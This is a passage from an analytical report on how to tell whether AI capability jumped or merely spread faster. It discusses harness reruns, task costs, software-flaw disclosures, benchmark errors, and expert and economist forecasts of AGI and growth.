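| 1 | 100 × 20% | 20 | 20 × 100% | 20 |
| 2 | 100 × 40% | 40 | 40 × 100% | 40 |
| 3 | 100 × 60% | 60 | 60 × 100% | 60 |
| 4 | 100 × 80% | 80 | 80 × 100% | 80 |
| 5 | 100 × 100% | 100 | 100 × 100% | 100 |

The effects are identical because capability and adoption can trade places in the formula. If g is the gain in each year and a is the share of users who adopt a gain after each delay, then:

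growth of the effect in year t = Σ g(s) × a(t − s) = Σ a(s) × g(t − s)

Different combinations of capability gains and adoption rates can also produce the same effects in less extreme cases. Suppose capability rises by 60 units and then by 40 a year later, and half of users adopt each gain immediately, 30% after one year and 20% after two. The effect grows by 30, 38, 24 and 8 units in successive years. Gains of 50, 30 and 20 units in successive years produce the same growth if 60% of users adopt each gain immediately and 40% a year later. Any series of effects that never falls could come from a single jump with slow adoption, or from gradual gains with instant adoption.

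Effect data limit how slow each process can have been. In this model, the variance in the timing of effects equals the variance in the timing of capability gains plus the variance in adoption delays. If all the effects arrive within a month, both processes must have been fast, but if they take five years, either could have been slow. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes treating AI as an ordinary technology if labour markets, schools and law adapt within years, and as a possible break with the past if AI overwhelms them within months. By the same reasoning, sudden disruption would show that both capability and its use had arrived quickly, but institutions that cope for years might be facing either slow progress or a jump in capability that few people have put to use.

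The model also leaves out two complications: better AI can speed up its own adoption, and a gain may have no effect until another bottleneck disappears. Sarma and colleagues think the dispute over the speed of diffusion may stay open until people can see much more capable systems face real obstacles. Measuring capability and adoption separately could narrow the dispute sooner.

### Measurements that can tell them apart

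The most direct evidence on capability comes from running successive models on the same test with the same harness, the software used to run the model. Evaluators also need to rerun old models with new harnesses. Suppose an old model scores 10% with an old harness and a new model scores 60% with a new one. If the old model would score 50% with the new harness, and the new model only 20% with the old one, most of the apparent jump came from the harness. The old model already had much of the ability, but people had not yet learned how to use it.

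Cost can produce a sudden change in use without any change in ability. If a firm repeats failed attempts until one succeeds:

cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose a firm can pay a person $50 for a task or use AI, which costs $20 per attempt and $5 per check and succeeds 40% of the time. Each completed task would cost an average of $62.50 with AI, so the firm employs the person. If the price of an attempt halves, the average falls to $37.50 and the firm switches to AI. It would also switch if the success rate rose to 60% at the original price, because the average would fall to about $42. The switch would look the same in the firm's records in both cases, so researchers need separate data on prices and success rates.

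Release dates are a late and sometimes misleading record of when a capability arrived. According to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. If every laboratory waited six weeks, the whole trend would only shift by six weeks. But if one developer held a model back for six months, its lead over other models would shrink by several months before outsiders could measure it.

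Comparing people who get access to AI early with those who get it late helps separate its effects from other changes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) discusses Danish research that compared firms by whether they had adopted generative AI. The research found a fall in young workers' employment similar to the American one, but the fall was not strongly linked to adoption. That is evidence against adoption as the cause, although some firms may have stopped hiring beginners because they expected to use AI later. Assigning access at random would give stronger evidence, since firms that choose to adopt early usually differ from the rest.

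The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for these and two other measurements.

| Observation | Jump, slow diffusion | Gradual capability, fast diffusion | Jump, fast effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive models on one test with one harness | One model far above trend | Every model close to trend | One model far above trend |
| Old models rerun with new harnesses | They stay far behind the new model | Each is slightly behind the next | They stay far behind the new model |
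| Cost per completed task | Falls sharply, years before most people switch | Falls steadily, and use keeps pace | Falls sharply, and use rises within months |
| Internal dates beside release dates | An internal leap, with most effects years after release | Steady internal progress, with small effects after each release | An internal leap, with large effects soon after release |
| Time from first demonstration to common use | Years | Months | Months |
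| Users with early and late access | A gap opens slowly as early users reorganise | A small gap that closes when others get access | A large gap that opens at once and closes when others get access |
| Effects while no new model appears | Keep growing for years | Soon level off | Leap, then level off |

Researchers need at least one good measurement of capability and one of adoption. They can't tell from test results alone whether the effects of a jump will spread slowly or quickly. When adoption is fast either way, the time to common use doesn't show whether capability jumped or grew gradually. The table omits gradual capability growth with slow diffusion, in which models would stay close to the trend and take years to reach common use.

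### Applying the table to software flaws

Epoch AI's monthly count of disclosed software flaws is one of the best data sets for separating a jump from the spread of its effects, because the dates of the main events are known. Results on fixed tests suggest a jump, since Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mythos was available internally before it was announced, which helps explain why disclosures had already risen in March, before the announcement. The rise continued until at least October, so the effects spread over months rather than weeks or years.

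The clear jump was in writing exploits, but disclosures depend mainly on finding flaws. The disclosures would also fit a gradual improvement in finding flaws that many more people suddenly began to use.

Four of the table's rows are empty for this data set:

- It has no results from old models searching the same software with new harnesses and the same budget.
- It has no cost per confirmed flaw for successive models.
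- It doesn't compare similar organisations with and without early access to Mythos.
- It includes no long period without a new model, because developers kept releasing them.

The easiest missing evidence to get would be a rerun of the search using Claude Opus 4.6, with the same tools and budget that Mythos had. If Opus 4.6 found most of the same flaws, more searching would explain most of the rise in disclosures. If it found few of them, the case for a jump in the ability to find flaws would be much stronger.

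### Errors that imitate a jump or slow diffusion

Some measurement errors are easy to mistake for evidence of one of the hypotheses. If a test's questions appeared in a model's training data, scores can leap while work hardly changes, because the model's real ability has hardly changed either. This looks like a jump whose effects are spreading slowly. Testing the model on new questions can expose the error. GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on exploits for recent flaws may be an example, though those flaws may also have been harder.

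A saturated benchmark hides a jump. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so a single fixed test can't cover five years of diffusion. They suggest tests with new questions every month, questions generated during the test, and secret question sets under strict access controls. But changing the questions also changes the difficulty, so evaluators would have to rerun some old models on each new version to keep the scores comparable.

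Choosing the test after a model comes out can make a jump appear or disappear, as it can for older technologies. Evaluators can avoid this by publishing the test, the expected trend and the threshold for a jump in advance.

Errors in data on AI's effects usually come from who reports and what they are asked. More complete records of software flaws look like faster discovery, and when the Census Bureau broadened its question, business use of AI appeared to surge. Restricted access has the opposite result, making firms look slow to adopt a model they can't yet use. When only about 50 organisations have access, the model's effects spread slowly even if everyone else would adopt it tomorrow.

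Users' own impressions are also unreliable. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speed-up of coding from AI rose from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. Part of that rise may come from changes in the respondents and the type of average, because the earlier figure is a median among the heaviest users of the company's coding agent and the later one is a geometric mean.

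### Rival forecasts of capability

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In August 2026 it estimated that real progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Its forecasts centre on the "Automated Coder", an AI that codes so well that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

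Its simplest model starts with how much AI speeds up coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the result doubles at a constant rate:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) ÷ (current speed-up − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, puts the current speed-up at two times, the doubling time at five months and the required speed-up at 20 times. With these values, the formula gives 21 months, or about May 2028. The date depends heavily on the current speed-up, which people measure badly. Anthropic's survey figure of four times moves the date to September 2027, and METR's lowest estimate of 1.04 times moves it to spring 2030. METR thinks its figures are too low, partly because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study.

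The group also makes forecasts from METR's time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the assumptions for each method and acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced them. Revenue also has the identification problem, because it depends on adoption as well as capability. If companies were still learning to use last year's models, revenue would grow even if the new models were no better.

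In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human work.

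These forecasts are closer together than their dates suggest, because an Automated Coder only has to master coding. The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as technically possible, with no government slowdown, whereas the panel's forecasts allow for anything that might happen.

A disagreement about capability remains. The median expert on the panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. During the survey, METR measured Mythos's 80% time horizon at just over three hours. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in about five and a half months. The experts had also predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos came close more than seven months before then.

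The two groups seem to disagree less about how quickly AI will spread. Experts on the panel gave a 70% chance, on average, that AI's impact by 2040 would at least match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity. They therefore expect very large effects well before their median date for AGI, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that society will adopt AI slowly.

Epoch AI notes that people who expect similar benchmark scores may still disagree about how much those scores reveal about general ability. It considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and the automation company Mechanize. More test results wouldn't settle their dispute unless they also agreed on which real tasks the tests should predict.

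### Economic forecasts if AI advances quickly

Karger and colleagues separated capability from its effects by asking people to forecast the economy under three scenarios for AI in 2030. Their final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, and 38 superforecasters. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. The table shows median forecasts for the United States.

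| Forecast | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Yearly growth in output, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% | 54% |

Even economists who assume that AI surpasses people at most tasks expect economic growth to stay within the range of the past century. Their most common explanation is that new technologies take a long time to spread. In this rapid scenario, they expect generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024.

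Karger and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in these forecasts comes from disagreement about AI and how much from disagreement about economics. For growth to 2030, the total divides as follows:

- 78.7% is each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario.
- 16.1% is disagreement about growth within a scenario.
- 4.9% is each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.
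- 0.3% is disagreement about which scenario will happen.

Nearly all the disagreement among economists is about AI's effects rather than its capabilities. This contradicts Tom Cunningham's earlier argument that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and differ on how fast AI will improve.

This result depends on economists expecting the effects to be small. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 5% chance and another gives it 25%. If both think the scenario would raise growth by 0.8 percentage points, this disagreement makes their growth forecasts differ by only 0.16 points. If both thought it would raise growth from 2.5% to 30%, as some theories of explosive growth suggest, their forecasts would differ by 5.5 points. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect AI to have enormous effects, even if Karger and colleagues are right about most economists.

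Two people who imagine the rapid scenario may also have different systems in mind, so some of their apparent disagreement about effects may be about capability. Karger and colleagues think this matters little, because the written explanations describe fairly similar systems. They also found that respondents to a February 2026 survey thought rapid progress more likely but gave similar economic forecasts, which supports their view that expectations about capability have little influence on most economic forecasts.

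Economic growth may not reflect some of AI's effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy, but output figures would leave out much of that benefit.

### What would count against each forecast by 2028

Forecasts are easier to test when people link them to particular measurements in advance. METR (2025) tried this in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely rapid acceleration and large social effects would be, given various hypothetical test results. The forecasts above allow similar tests.

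| Expectation | Evidence against it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: an Automated Coder in about 2028 | Controlled trials at leading laboratories find a coding speed-up below three times at the end of 2027, when his figures imply about ten times, and no government has slowed development |
| The expert panel: AGI in about 2050 | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in many unrelated office occupations, on new tasks and at no more than five times the human cost |
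| Economists: modest effects even if AI advances rapidly | AI reaches the rapid scenario's abilities, and it assists far more than a quarter of working hours or productivity grows much faster than the 3.2% a year they expect in that scenario |

The thresholds in the table are judgements, and a missed threshold would lower confidence in a forecast but not refute it. For example, Brendan Halstead, another forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gives a 40% chance that an Automated Coder will not exist by January 2030, so its absence in 2028 would be only weak evidence against his forecast.

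Economic averages will also be slow to change. If American output grew by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2027, it would have to grow by 10% in both 2028 and 2029 to lift the five-year average to 5.5%, the top of the economists' usual range for the rapid scenario. Ordinary growth in 2028 would fit all three expectations in the table. Trials of coding speed, tests on new professional tasks and records of working hours could distinguish between them sooner.
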